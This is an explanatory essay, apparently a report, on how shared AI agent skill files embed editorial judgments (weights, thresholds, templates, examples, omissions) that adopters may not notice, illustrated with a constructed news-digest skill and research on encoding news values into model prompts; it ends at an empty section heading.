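# Values and editorial choices inside shared agent skills

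## What agent skills are and how people share them

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent loads when a task requires them. The main instructions are written in ordinary language in a file named SKILL.md, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. People write skills for work they would otherwise have to explain in every conversation, such as reviewing code, filling in forms or drawing up grant budgets. Many authors publish their skills, and strangers install them.

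An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a plain chatbot, which answers messages with text, an agent can also act. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as language models running in a loop, in which the model takes in the situation, reasons about it, uses an outside tool and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal. To complete an application form, for instance, an agent might open the file, list the blank fields, fill them in and check the saved copy.

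Such an agent usually lacks local knowledge, such as how a particular office numbers its invoices or what a particular journal expects of an abstract. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, designed skills to supply that knowledge. Its launch article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire.

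### How an agent loads a skill

A SKILL.md file has two parts, a short header followed by a body. The header must give the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The author can add optional fields, such as a licence or the software the skill needs. The body contains the instructions, and the specification sets no rules about its content. According to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), virtually all skills contain instructions in natural language and 78% also contain code.

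An agent loads skills in three stages, a sequence that the format's maintainers call progressive disclosure in Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*. When a session starts, the agent's software searches certain folders for skills and places the name and description of each in the model's context, the text the model can draw on while it works. This takes 50 to 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent can have dozens of skills installed without using much of the context. At this stage the model does not have the skills' instructions.

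When a request comes in, the model judges whether any of the descriptions fits it. Most products rely on this judgment and do no keyword matching. If the model finds a match, it opens SKILL.md, and the whole body enters the context. The maintainers recommend keeping the body under 5,000 tokens. The body may point to scripts or reference files, which the model opens or runs only if the task needs them.

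Anthropic illustrates the sequence with one of its own skills, for working with PDF files. Its SKILL.md refers to two other files, one with general reference material and one about forms. When a user asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude reads SKILL.md and then the file about forms. It can also run a ready-made Python script to extract the form's fields, and it doesn't need to load the script's code into its context to do so. Claude doesn't open the file about forms for tasks that don't involve them.

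The matching step can fail. In January 2026, Vercel, a cloud hosting company, tested a skill containing documentation for Next.js, a framework for building websites. The agent never opened the available skill in 56% of the test cases, according to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. Newer models may do better, but the step still depends on a model's judgment. Users can skip this step by calling a skill by name.

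Once an agent loads the body of a skill, the text tends to stay in its context. Agents shorten or drop older messages when the context fills up, but the Agent Skills guide advises developers to exempt skill text, because an agent that loses its instructions partway through a task continues without any visible error. An instruction the agent read at the start of a long session can therefore still affect its work at the end.

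### Prompts, project files and software libraries

A one-off prompt is an instruction that a user types for the task at hand. The user knows what it contains because they wrote it, and it doesn't affect the next conversation. A skill stays on disk, is used again whenever a matching task comes up, and can reach people who had no part in writing it. Saved prompts fall between the two. In many agents, a user can store a prompt and run it by typing a slash and a name. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) places these slash commands on a continuum with skills, where the user decides when a command runs but the model can also start a skill when a task matches it.

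Many software projects also keep a standing instruction file for agents. Over 60,000 open-source projects use the best-known format, AGENTS.md, which its makers call "a README for agents." A typical file gives the commands for setting up the project and a few style rules, such as single quotes and no semicolons. The file is specific to one project and the agent's software loads it for every task, whereas a skill covers one kind of task and can be used in different projects.

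A software library is a closer comparison, since programmers also publish libraries for others to reuse. But a library is code, so a program that calls one of its functions gets that function every time, and checking tools can catch a faulty call before the program runs. Destefanis points out that skills have no such safeguard and that a model can fail to select a skill, or ignore part of one it selects, without producing an error. Libraries also come with version numbers and package managers, programs that track which version each project uses. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* notes that skills mostly circulate without either.

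Gao and colleagues contrast skills with ordinary documentation. A person reading an outdated manual can notice the discrepancy and work around it, whereas an agent that reads an outdated SKILL.md acts on it.

### From one company's feature to a shared format

Anthropic released skills on 16 October 2025. Within weeks, developers had published thousands of them on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and written software to load them into competing agents. On 18 December 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard that any company could adopt, but kept control of it for the time being. As of August 2026, the standard still had no technical charter or release schedule, and a move to a foundation was an open question, according to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, an essay from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO).

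On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) names engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies as maintainers, and proposes starting with versioned releases, a formal process for changing the standard, and security guidance. The foundation already looked after AGENTS.md (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

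The foundation's figures for that date are more than 70 agent platforms, over 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Angie Jones's *Agent Skills* (2026), the foundation's post on the donation, traces the last two numbers to skills.sh, a registry (a public catalogue of skills) that Vercel runs. Both are therefore one company's counts of activity on its own site. In March 2026, *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* reported over 2 million listings on another marketplace, SkillsMP. That site collects skill files from public code repositories automatically, whereas skills.sh, according to Gao and colleagues, lists only skills that developers have added with its install command.

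Installations are also very uneven. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), a summary of Vercel's report on the APIs.io catalogue, reports that the top 375 skills account for 62% of all installations, an average of roughly 460,000 each. Nearly half of all skills had exactly one installation. The total of a million skills is therefore a poor measure of how much people use them.

People also share skills outside public registries. Gao and colleagues distinguish skills on a public registry from those that developers keep inside a project alongside its code. Copying a folder is enough to pass a skill on, and in the *GitSkills* (2026) dataset about half of the files collected from GitHub are exact copies of another. Companies also run internal libraries. Jones reports that engineers at Block share hundreds of skills for work such as incident response and code review, and that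 at the marketing firm Brainlabs a person reviews each submission before colleagues' agents receive it. Inside a firm, an adopter (the person who installs or copies a skill) can often ask the author why a line is there, whereas on a public registry the two have usually never met.

### Embedded and inherited choices

Jones presents the transfer of judgment as a benefit of skills. Colleagues who share a skill pass on "the thinking they've already put into the task", and a team's library contains decisions its members have worked through. Some of those decisions settle questions on which informed people could reasonably differ. An embedded choice is an instruction, example or omission in a skill that settles such a question. For instance, a skill for compiling a news digest might tell the agent to leave out any story that only one outlet has reported, a rule that some editors would agree with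 and others would not.

Much of a skill consists of facts and plain technical steps. "A SKILL.md file must begin with a header" is a fact about the format, and anyone can check it against the specification. A plain technical step is one that competent people would carry out to the same effect. GW OSPO describes a skill for materials simulations that has the agent compute the CFL number, which helps to show whether a simulation's time steps are small enough to keep it stable. The skill's scripts do the arithmetic, and nobody would argue for guessing the number instead. The same essay describes a skill distilled from a university course on scientific writing, which includes a rule on when the passive voice is acceptable. Good editors disagree about that, so the rule is an embedded choice. The agent also tags each fault by severity, and editors could disagree about any such ranking too.

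The border is not always clear. Another skill from the essay builds research budgets at Syracuse University. It contains the salary cap of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder. The cap is a fact, but it can change from year to year. An author can write this year's figure into the file or have the agent look it up each time, and people could reasonably differ over which is better. GW OSPO warns that if the figure is in the file, the skill will keep producing well-formatted budgets that look reliable after the rules have changed.

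Technical steps can involve editorial choices too. The Agent Skills documentation gives the example of extracting text from a PDF, which several libraries can do, and recommends that the author name one, pdfplumber. If all the libraries return the same text, the choice is purely technical. But if one of them garbles tables or footnotes in the documents at hand, whoever picked the library has also decided part of what the agent will read. The documentation uses this example to illustrate its advice to "Provide defaults, not menus", which means that where several approaches would work, the author should pick one and mention the others briefly. A default is the option used unless someone chooses another. The advice is sensible for PDF tools, since an agent given four equal options may waste time trying them. But it also applies to any other question with several workable answers, including questions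 on which people disagree.

An embedded choice becomes an inherited choice once it governs an adopter's agent, whether or not the adopter knows about it. When Duncan Brown of Syracuse made his own version of the scientific writing skill, he added guidance for physicists and recorded in a separate file what he had changed and why. The rules he kept are inherited choices, even though he evidently knew them well. Someone who installs the same skill without opening it inherits those rules too.

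### What the adopter sees

Adopters can miss a choice embedded in a skill even when its author has not hidden it. SKILL.md is plain text, and the Agent Skills documentation lists this as an advantage because anyone can read the file and understand what the skill does. But normal use doesn't require anyone to read it. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh, invites visitors to install skills "with a single command". After that, the adopter makes requests, the agent decides when to load the body of the file, and the adopter gets a result.

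The description is unlikely to reveal much. It is limited to 1,024 characters, and its main job is to make the model select the skill at the right moments. The official guidance therefore tells authors to describe what the user wants to achieve and leave out the skill's internal mechanics. An author who follows this guidance will put a rule about single-source stories in the body, where the agent reads it but the adopter probably does not. The guide also advises developers to let the model open a skill's files without asking the user for permission each time, because constant requests would interrupt the work. This can make the rule even easier for the adopter to overlook.

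Users can also learn little about a skill's embedded choices from its results. GW OSPO argues that a skill's author has the expertise and the user, by design, needs less of it, so the user often cannot judge the output. That argument concerns errors, which an expert could find by checking, but an embedded choice may not produce any. For example, every item in a news digest can be accurate, yet nothing in the digest shows that a rule excluded other stories.

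Security checks look for threats rather than editorial choices. Anthropic advises users to read a skill's files before installing it from a less trusted source, paying particular attention to code and connections to outside networks. Published audits have likewise searched for malicious behaviour. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026), which examined 878 cybersecurity skills, points out that a harmless skill can still mislead. If its file does not explain what evidence the skill expects and what it covers, users may have to infer hidden assumptions or may trust the output too much. No published study appears to have measured how often adopters overlook embedded choices, so the claim that these choices go unseen is an inference from how the format works, though a fairly direct one.

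People may soon stop seeing even a skill's name and description. *Skill-Composer* (2026) presents a method that lets an agent pick a set of skills from several marketplaces, judging them only by how well they fit the task and how well they perform. The paper acknowledges that a marketplace record does not show who published a skill, and that the user cannot see which skills the agent has combined.

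## Where judgments sit inside a skill file

An adopter who reads a skill can still miss the judgments in it, because they can be almost anywhere in the file. Agent Skills' *Specification* recommends that the body include steps, examples and common edge cases, and leaves the rest to the author.

Judgment is also much of what makes a skill useful. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers move knowledge out of models and into the files and software around them. It divides a skill's contents into procedures, decision heuristics and normative constraints. Procedures are sequences of steps. Decision heuristics are rules of thumb for an agent's choices, such as which option to try first or how much evidence is enough. Normative constraints set the conditions for acceptable work, since a method can succeed technically and still break a safety rule or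 a company's policy.

Written heuristics save an agent from working out its own policy at every decision, so it spends less effort and behaves more consistently. Zhou and colleagues call heuristics one of the main ways a skill captures an expert's style, including the trade-offs the expert prefers. But experts prefer different trade-offs, so two experienced editors can each have a well-tested rule for choosing a lead story and still choose different stories. The review recommends that a skill specify what it can do, where it applies, what it assumes, and what constraints it works under, and that it include some examples and counterexamples. An author could do all of that without marking which rules reflect personal preference.

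Authors may not notice when they put a preference into a skill. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends working through a task with Claude and then asking it to turn the session into a skill. In the guide's data analysis example, the new skill includes the user's rule about leaving out test accounts. Anthropic also lets users record themselves doing a task for about ten minutes and suggests that they explain aloud how they choose between two options. Claude then proposes a skill based on the recording. Either method can turn a habit that one person showed once into a standing instruction for everyone who installs the skill.

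### A constructed example

The skill below is an invented example that compiles a digest of city news. "Prominence" means how well known the people in a story are.

```
name: city-news-digest
description: Compiles a daily digest of city news. Use when the
  user asks for local headlines or a morning briefing.

1. Collect today's stories from the outlets listed in
   references/outlets.md. Ignore all other outlets.
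2. Rate each story from 0 to 10 for people affected, conflict
   and prominence.
3. Score = 0.5 x people affected + 0.3 x conflict
   + 0.2 x prominence.
4. Drop stories that score below 4. The highest score leads.
   If two stories tie, lead with the newer one.
5. Name anyone charged with a crime.
6. NEVER include opinion pieces.
7. Write one lead story (80 words) and up to four briefs
   (20 words each).

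Example of a lead: "Mayor and deputy clash over parking fees"
```

Real skills are longer. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median SKILL.md length of 7,352 characters across 7,577 skills with more than 1,000 installations each, which a person could read in several minutes. The arrangement of the text is a bigger obstacle than its length, because the constraints on a single operation tend to be scattered across the document and mixed with narrative. A reader who wants to know how a skill ranks stories, for example, may have to piece the answer together from several places.

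The estimates of visibility below are likewise inferences, based on how authors lay out the files and how agents use them.

### The description

The description is the easiest part to see because it is short, it comes first, and registries and agents display it. The author's judgment here is about scope, since the model uses the description to pick a skill. If the digest's author had written "use for any question about the city", the same ranking of stories would also shape answers to people who only wanted to know whether the trams were running.

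Some authors also state when an agent should not use the skill. Gao and colleagues quote a documentation skill that excludes comments inside code from its scope. But in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 138,133 public skills and found that 52.3% lacked guidance on when to use them. Without that guidance, the model has to infer the scope from the rest of the description.

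### Weights, thresholds and ties

Suppose two stories come in on the same morning. A water pipe has burst and cut off several districts, and the agent rates this story 9 for people affected, 2 for conflict and 1 for prominence. Two well-known councillors have also quarrelled, and the agent rates that story 2, 8 and 8. The scores are:

- water pipe: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.3
- council quarrel: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.0

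The pipe leads. If another author swapped the first two weights, the quarrel would lead with a score of 6.2, and the pipe, at 3.9, would fall below the cut-off of 4 and drop out of the digest. Both digests would be accurate, well written and correctly formatted, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to think it less competent than the other.

A much smaller change has the same effect on the lead. If prominence keeps its weight of 0.2 and people affected has a weight of *w*, conflict has a weight of 0.8 − *w*, and the pipe outscores the quarrel by 13*w* − 6.2. The lead therefore changes when *w* falls below about 0.477.

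| Weights (people affected, conflict, prominence) | Water pipe | Council quarrel | Lead story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 5.30 | 5.00 | Water pipe |
| 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 | 5.09 | 5.18 | Council quarrel |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 3.90 | 6.20 | Council quarrel |

The weights are easy to find in the file because numbers stand out in prose, but their effect on the results is much harder to see. Few people would object to 0.47 in place of 0.50, and only running the formula on actual stories shows that the difference can matter. The choice of criteria is even easier to overlook. The formula doesn't account for whether a story is useful to residents or exposes a problem that will last for years, and a reader focused on whether 0.5 is too high may not think to ask why.

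The formula also looks more exact than it is, because the model supplies the ratings. If the model rated the quarrel 9 for conflict instead of 8, both stories would score 5.3 and the tie-breaking rule would determine the lead.

Software that grades skills also uses weights. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes an automated checker that gives correctness a weight of 0.35, discoverability and reliability 0.25 each, and efficiency 0.15. Someone who cared more about efficiency could raise its weight and rank the same skills differently. The efficiency rules also cover hedging language, so an author who presents a rule as one reasonable option among several might lose points.

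A threshold is as easy to spot in a skill file as a weight, but the output doesn't show what it excluded. Gao and colleagues mention a clean-code skill that flags any function longer than 100 lines or with more than three parameters. Programmers disagree about both limits. In its guide, Anthropic warns authors against unexplained numbers, such as a timeout of 47 seconds, and asks for a reason beside each one. Readers can then decide whether they agree with the reason.

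*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reprints the opening of a published skill for validating laboratory methods, which contains almost no numerical criteria and states that this is deliberate. Users have to get the criteria from elsewhere and set them before they collect any data. The laboratory therefore decides how much error is acceptable, and a reader learns this from the first few lines.

Tie-breaking rules are easy to miss because they are short and look routine. "Lead with the newer one", for example, puts a quarrel that started at breakfast ahead of a pipe that burst at three in the morning. Most skills seem to have no explicit section on such cases. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) sorted the sections of 238 skills by content, with each skill taken from a different popular code repository. Only 10.5% had a section on handling ambiguous situations, 8.8% had a decision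 tree, and 1.3% covered what to do when instructions conflict. These figures may miss rules that appear inside a numbered step, as the digest's tie-breaker does.

Skill authors seem to follow the advice to provide a default. Hong and colleagues collected recommendations from 29 online sources and treated departures from them as defects. One defect is listing several tools without recommending one, and their detector found it in only 8% of the files.

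### Source lists and prohibitions

The digest's list of approved outlets is in a separate file. Someone who reads only SKILL.md will see that the list exists but not which outlets are on it. The second file shows which ones are included, but noticing which are missing takes local knowledge. If the only outlet to report the burst pipe was a neighbourhood blog that isn't on the list, the story never gets a score, so the weights don't affect it.

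Nearly half of the popular skills that Zhang, Kang and colleagues examined consist of a single SKILL.md, so there is no second file to overlook. Where a skill does include scripts, a judgment can be harder to find, since a reader may never open them. The same paper describes an audiobook skill whose instructions are to join several audio files into one. Its code also deletes the original files afterward, a step missing from the instructions. The deletion is a defect, while the digest's formula would be a legitimate choice in any file, but the formula would be just as easy to overlook in a script.

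Prohibitions are probably the most noticeable rules in the body of a skill, because authors write them with words like "never" and often in capitals. But this emphasis is a poor guide to how contestable a rule is. Anthropic's guide suggests stronger wording when Claude fails to apply a rule, such as changing "always filter" to "MUST filter". Capitals may therefore mark the rules that models tend not to follow, and a rule that people disagree about can stay in plain type if models follow it readily.

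The digest skill puts its ban on opinion pieces in capitals, which few readers would dispute in a news summary. Its line about naming anyone charged with a crime has no emphasis, although it could do lasting harm to someone a court later acquits, and news organisations differ on when to name suspects. A reader would see the line but might take it for ordinary practice.

### Templates and worked examples

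A template can affect what an agent concludes, though it is easy to mistake for mere formatting. Anthropic's guide includes a sample report template that the agent must always use, with an executive summary, key findings and recommendations. An agent that has to fill in a "Recommendations" section will probably recommend something, even when the evidence supports no action. This strict version is meant for cases such as data formats, and the guide offers a looser one for when the agent should adapt the structure to the analysis.

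The digest's template contains similar decisions. It requires a lead story even on days when little happened, gives that story four times as many words as any other, and has no place for correcting yesterday's mistakes.

Judgments are harder to notice in worked examples, because people tend to treat examples as illustrations of rules stated elsewhere. Yet examples can influence a model more than the rules do. The guide advises authors to include them because they convey style and level of detail more clearly than descriptions alone. It gives three sample commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. One of them covers two changes, an update to outside software and a rewrite of the error handling, which many programmers would put in separate commits. The rule below the examples concerns only the format of the message, so an agent could learn from the example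 alone that combining changes is fine.

Examples can also override a rule. Camassa and Shiller's *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models can stop following an instruction after they see repeated examples that contradict it, and follow the pattern in the examples instead. The digest's only example is a headline about a clash between politicians, although the digest's formula gives the most weight to the number of people affected. One such example may have little effect, but five might lead the agent to favour quarrels when it rates stories or writes headlines, though the study did not test this setting.

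Examples seem to be common in skills, but authors often don't label them. In Hong and colleagues' sample, 17.7% of skills had an examples section, but their detector flagged only 34% as lacking examples. If the detector is roughly right, about two thirds of skills contain examples, often in sections about something else.

### What the file leaves out

The digest skill has no rule for what to do when prosecutors drop the charges against someone the digest named last week. It also doesn't require the agent to look for the accused person's side of the story. These omissions leave both decisions to the model.

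Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what models do in such cases in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each included only some of them, and checked whether the output met the others anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a travel assistant warning about the weather. A rule about dropped charges also applies only in certain circumstances. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably guess better.

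Unstated requirements were also less stable. When a developer replaced a model with a newer version, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An agent could therefore handle some questions differently after a model update even though nobody has changed the skill. Stating every requirement wouldn't fully solve this, because in the same experiments models followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew.

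Anthropic's guide recommends giving only general direction when several approaches are valid and the right one depends on context. An author who follows this advice embeds fewer of their own preferences, but without a rule for which story leads, the model's training will determine the choice.

Listing only some criteria in a skill can affect an agent more than listing none. The consultancy Made by Many argues in *What makes a good agentic skill* that a skill which merely restates what a model already knows "is not neutral", because it narrows the model to the author's paraphrase. By this reasoning, a digest skill with three criteria would make an agent set aside other considerations it would otherwise have weighed. The argument is plausible, but the firm acknowledges that it has made no controlled comparison of results with and without its skills.

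Omissions are the hardest judgments to notice, since there is no text to object to. AI reviewers are particularly bad at finding them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models did poorly at identifying what was missing from a document, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in models that check medical notes against consultation transcripts. They made 500 pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single planted error, and measured how well the models told them apart on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

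The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A skill file has no transcript to check it against, so someone would first have to list the questions that a news digest ought to settle.

People may be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But physicians know what belongs in a medical note, and people who adopt a skill often lack comparable expertise in its subject.

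An author can make an omission visible by stating it. *AbsenceBench* found that models did substantially better when a placeholder marked where text was missing. The laboratory skill's statement that it lacks numerical criteria may help human readers in the same way.

### How often skills contain these parts

Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed count so far. They started from a standard reference work that divides software engineering into 18 areas, such as design, testing and security, and chose ten skills for each area, 180 in all. Two of them split every file into sections and labelled each section by its content, allowing more than one label. They worked through the first 40 skills together to agree on the labels, then labelled the rest separately and checked each other's work. They ended up with 69 labels, which they grouped into 17 subthemes and six themes.

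| Theme | Typical content | Share of the 180 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and orchestrating the task | When to use the skill, order of steps | 100% |
| Running the execution lifecycle | Setup, tools, form of the output | 89% |
| Grounding domain knowledge | Concepts, facts and defaults, references | 85% |
| Governing agent conduct | Prohibitions, recommended practices | 81% |
| Ensuring output quality | Checks, recovery from failures | 69% |
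| User and agent coordination | Asking for approval, handing off work | 68% |

The theme of agent conduct covers recommended practices, which appear in 77% of the skills, and prohibitions or other constraints, which appear in 45%. Built-in facts and defaults, including thresholds and look-up tables, appear in 38%. Half of the skills prescribe the form of the output, often with a template. A small subset imposes ethical rules, such as requiring inclusive language in place of gendered pronouns. Gao and colleagues give no figure for this subset.

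These shares show where judgments could sit, not how many skills contain an embedded choice. A recommended practice may be one that every competent programmer follows. A prohibition may only prevent a technical fault, as when one skill in the sample forbids a particular tag in a performance-monitoring tool. Contestable choices can also appear under other themes. Severity grades, for example, belong to output quality.

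The shares are also not rates for all skills, because the sample was balanced across software topics. Software construction, which is mostly writing code, accounts for 28.3% of the registry skills in the study but only ten of the 180 in the sample. The mix of topics matters a great deal because the share of skills that prescribe the form of the output ranges from none in one area to 90% in another. The researchers also excluded skills unrelated to software engineering, more than a quarter of those they had collected, so a skill for compiling city news could not have been in the sample.

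## Newsworthiness, naming and source trust as written into skills

Anyone who writes a skill for news work takes a position on questions that editors have argued about for decades. In a training video for newsrooms, OpenAI describes a skill as a reusable template for a brief, covering its structure, the claims that need review and "what sources should be cited." Competent editors could make different choices about each of these.

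Joe Amditis, of the Center for Cooperative Media in New Jersey, publishes a collection of such skills under the username jamditis. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude skills for journalism* (2026) lists thirteen core journalism skills in the collection, for tasks such as fact-checking, crisis coverage and public records requests. Few people seem to have installed them. The registry page, skills.sh's *jamditis/claude-skills-journalism*, shows 160 installations of the source-verification skill and 143 of the fact-checking skill, compared with about 4,600 for a web-scraping skill in the same collection. These files are useful examples of how a knowledgeable author writes editorial rules for an agent, but weak evidence of what most news agents do.

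### What counts as news

News values are the criteria by which journalists select stories. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, studied how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, such as being unexpected, being negative, or involving elite countries or people. They also suggested that the factors add up, and that an event weak on one factor can make up for it on another.

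*What is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2017) revised the list after examining British newspapers and the stories people shared most on social media. Its fifteen values include exclusivity, conflict, celebrity, shareability, bad news and good news. Another is the news organisation's own agenda, so two skilled editors may choose different stories simply because they work for different papers. The textbook chapter *News Values* cautions that the list mostly reflects Western democracies, where scholars have done most of their research.

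Both studies describe what newspapers print. A skill that contains such a list turns the description into an instruction, which needs its own justification. For example, the fact that newspapers publish celebrity stories is not by itself a reason for an agent to prefer them.

rysweet, in *Journalist Analyst Skill* (version 1.0.0), gives an agent seven "classic" criteria: timeliness, proximity, impact, prominence, conflict, human interest and novelty. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Journalist Analyst* page first recorded the skill on 3 June 2026 and shows 259 installations. The same seven appear in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *communication values*, so the author seems to have passed on a standard American teaching list. The skill then adds three "modern" criteria, one of which is shareability, with the question "Will audience share this?" Some editors would accept that as a sign of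 public interest, while others would see it as a reason to be careful.

The skill doesn't rank or weight the criteria, although they often conflict. Penn State World Campus notes that people who make news close to an audience are unlikely to be prominent. A University of Colorado Boulder handout illustrates prominence by contrasting the basketball player Magic Johnson, whose HIV diagnosis made headlines around the world, with the many people who died of AIDS the same day.

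The burst pipe and the council quarrel from the constructed digest show how much this gap matters. The skill's only guidance on combining the criteria is that "Multiple criteria increase newsworthiness." An agent that only counted them would lead with the quarrel, which meets four (timeliness, proximity, prominence and conflict), over the pipe, which meets three (timeliness, proximity and impact). But the training organisation Media Helping Media advises in *spotting a news story* that "The more people it touches, the bigger the news", which favours the pipe.

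The skill's worked examples use different newsworthiness criteria from its rules. In one, a government announces a $500 billion stimulus package, and in another, a major technology company has collected users' data deceptively. The assessments cover impact, prominence, conflict and timeliness, and add magnitude or public interest, but neither includes proximity, human interest or novelty. Since models can follow examples more closely than rules, an agent might learn from these that news is mainly about large institutions. Nobody appears to have tested this with the skill.

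Code can contain a news judgment too. *Crisis communications* by jamditis (version 1.0.0, created 26 December 2025) includes a short function that checks whether an event needs to go to someone more senior. It returns "yes" if there are more than five unconfirmed claims, or if the description contains the word "fatalities", "official" or "government". A burst pipe that cuts off several districts would meet none of these conditions unless the description used one of those words. But a list further down the same file gives "Significant local impact" as a reason to involve an editor, so whether the pipe is referred upward depends on whether the agent uses the function or the list.

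Some skills leave the final choice to a person. *Newsjack Triage*, a public relations skill on skills.sh, helps agencies find ongoing news stories a client could comment on. The agent sorts stories into tiers, but its instructions include "you do not silently kill," and it must show every big, fresh story to a person. That person has more to look through than with the digest skill's cut-off score, but can see what the agent would have ranked low.

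### Turning editors' criteria into prompts

Two research projects have written news criteria into model prompts and compared the results with human judgment. Neither used the SKILL.md format, but their prompts contain the same kind of instructions as a skill.

For *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), Mel and Noir worked with A European Perspective, a news exchange among European public broadcasters that takes in about two thousand stories a day. A committee of mostly senior editors had defined four criteria for choosing stories to promote. The versions written for editors were short, because experienced journalists could fill in the rest from their own standards. The versions for models were longer, with definitions, exclusions and examples.

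Mel and Noir describe the longer versions as faithful extensions of the originals, but in places the longer versions add rules on points the originals left open. The editors' guide to "forward-looking" stories favours constructive approaches to problems. The model guide adds an instruction to exclude stories "considered negative or repetitive", even though bad news is one of the values Harcup and O'Neill found in newspapers. It also says that a byline naming only a news agency, such as Reuters, doesn't count as original reporting.

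The scoring rules involve further choices. Each criterion is worth up to five points. For diversity, a story gets one point each for:

- a focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority
- a focus on a disadvantaged age group or a disability
- a focus on a gender or sexual minority
- a personal view or testimony
- details of the group's vulnerability or of the effect on it

A moving, well-reported story about a Roma village could therefore score three at most, unless it also dealt with age or disability and with gender or sexuality. A story about poor farming families who belong to no listed group could score only two. An editor might well consider either story an excellent example of diversity, and the short definition, "Stories about under-reported communities that add new voices and perspectives", would allow that.

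To test the prompts, the researchers had 27 of the 30 editors they recruited, along with eight language models, rate 30 randomly chosen articles. They measured the editors' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which here shows how reliably the panel's average score distinguishes between articles (1 is perfect).

| Criterion | Short description | Reliability of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
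| In-depth analysis | Expert analysis based on facts | 0.942 |
| Cross-border relevance | Matters to a wider European audience | 0.891 |
| Diversity | New voices from under-reported communities | 0.791 |
| Forward-looking | Constructive approaches to common problems | 0.747 |

These figures can make individual editors seem to agree more than they did. An average over many people can be reliable even when each of them is erratic. If *R* is the reliability of the average and *k* is the number of editors, the reliability of a single editor is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). With ten editors, for example, a value of 0.747 for the average corresponds to about 0.23 for one editor, and 0.942 corresponds to about 0.62. The editors' individual scores also differed widely, with one editor giving the articles an average of 0.18 for diversity and another giving them 3.2.

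The models came fairly close to the panel's average. The two best, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each picked four of the five articles the editors ranked highest. (The paper reports this as 75%, but its table shows four out of five.) GPT-4o picked three, and the weakest models picked two. Two random lists of five from 30 articles would share 0.83 articles on average, so even the weakest models did better than chance. With only 30 articles, though, the differences between models mean little. The models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably follow such a guide more closely. The editors disagreed with one another, so even a model that matched the panel's average perfectly would be reproducing a compromise.

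The second project covered a narrower subject, newsrooms' use of generative AI. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to find stories about it. After studying earlier research and testing drafts on sample articles, they chose four criteria: timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience. In the final prompt, general appeal has twice the weight of the others.

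As with the digest's formula, the weights can affect which story comes first. A general-interest newspaper might want the double weight, but a trade publication for editors might not.

Three of the researchers rated the newsworthiness of 75 uses of AI from 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. Their agreement was low, with Cohen's kappa between 0.034 and 0.290 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Five OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5, matched the average human rating exactly in 14% to 46% of cases and came within one point in 72% to 92%.

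The researchers then ran the system for a week, using o3, and a reporter on the beat rated a random sample of 20 results. The system's average score was close to the reporter's (3.27 and 3.47), but their scores matched exactly in only 26.7% of cases and came within one point in 46.7%. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time. The field test shows that the earlier figures didn't carry over to daily work, but the sample is too small to show that the system is worse than guessing. The reporter wanted concrete details and evidence of real use, while the model overrated vague descriptions of clever technology. Even so, the reporter and the system both gave high ratings to three leads that the reporter hadn't known about.

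A better model could reduce some of these errors, but it couldn't remove the disagreement among the three human raters, who all work in the same field and rated the same articles. Anyone who writes a newsworthiness rule into a skill has to choose one of several defensible answers or average them.

### When to name a suspect

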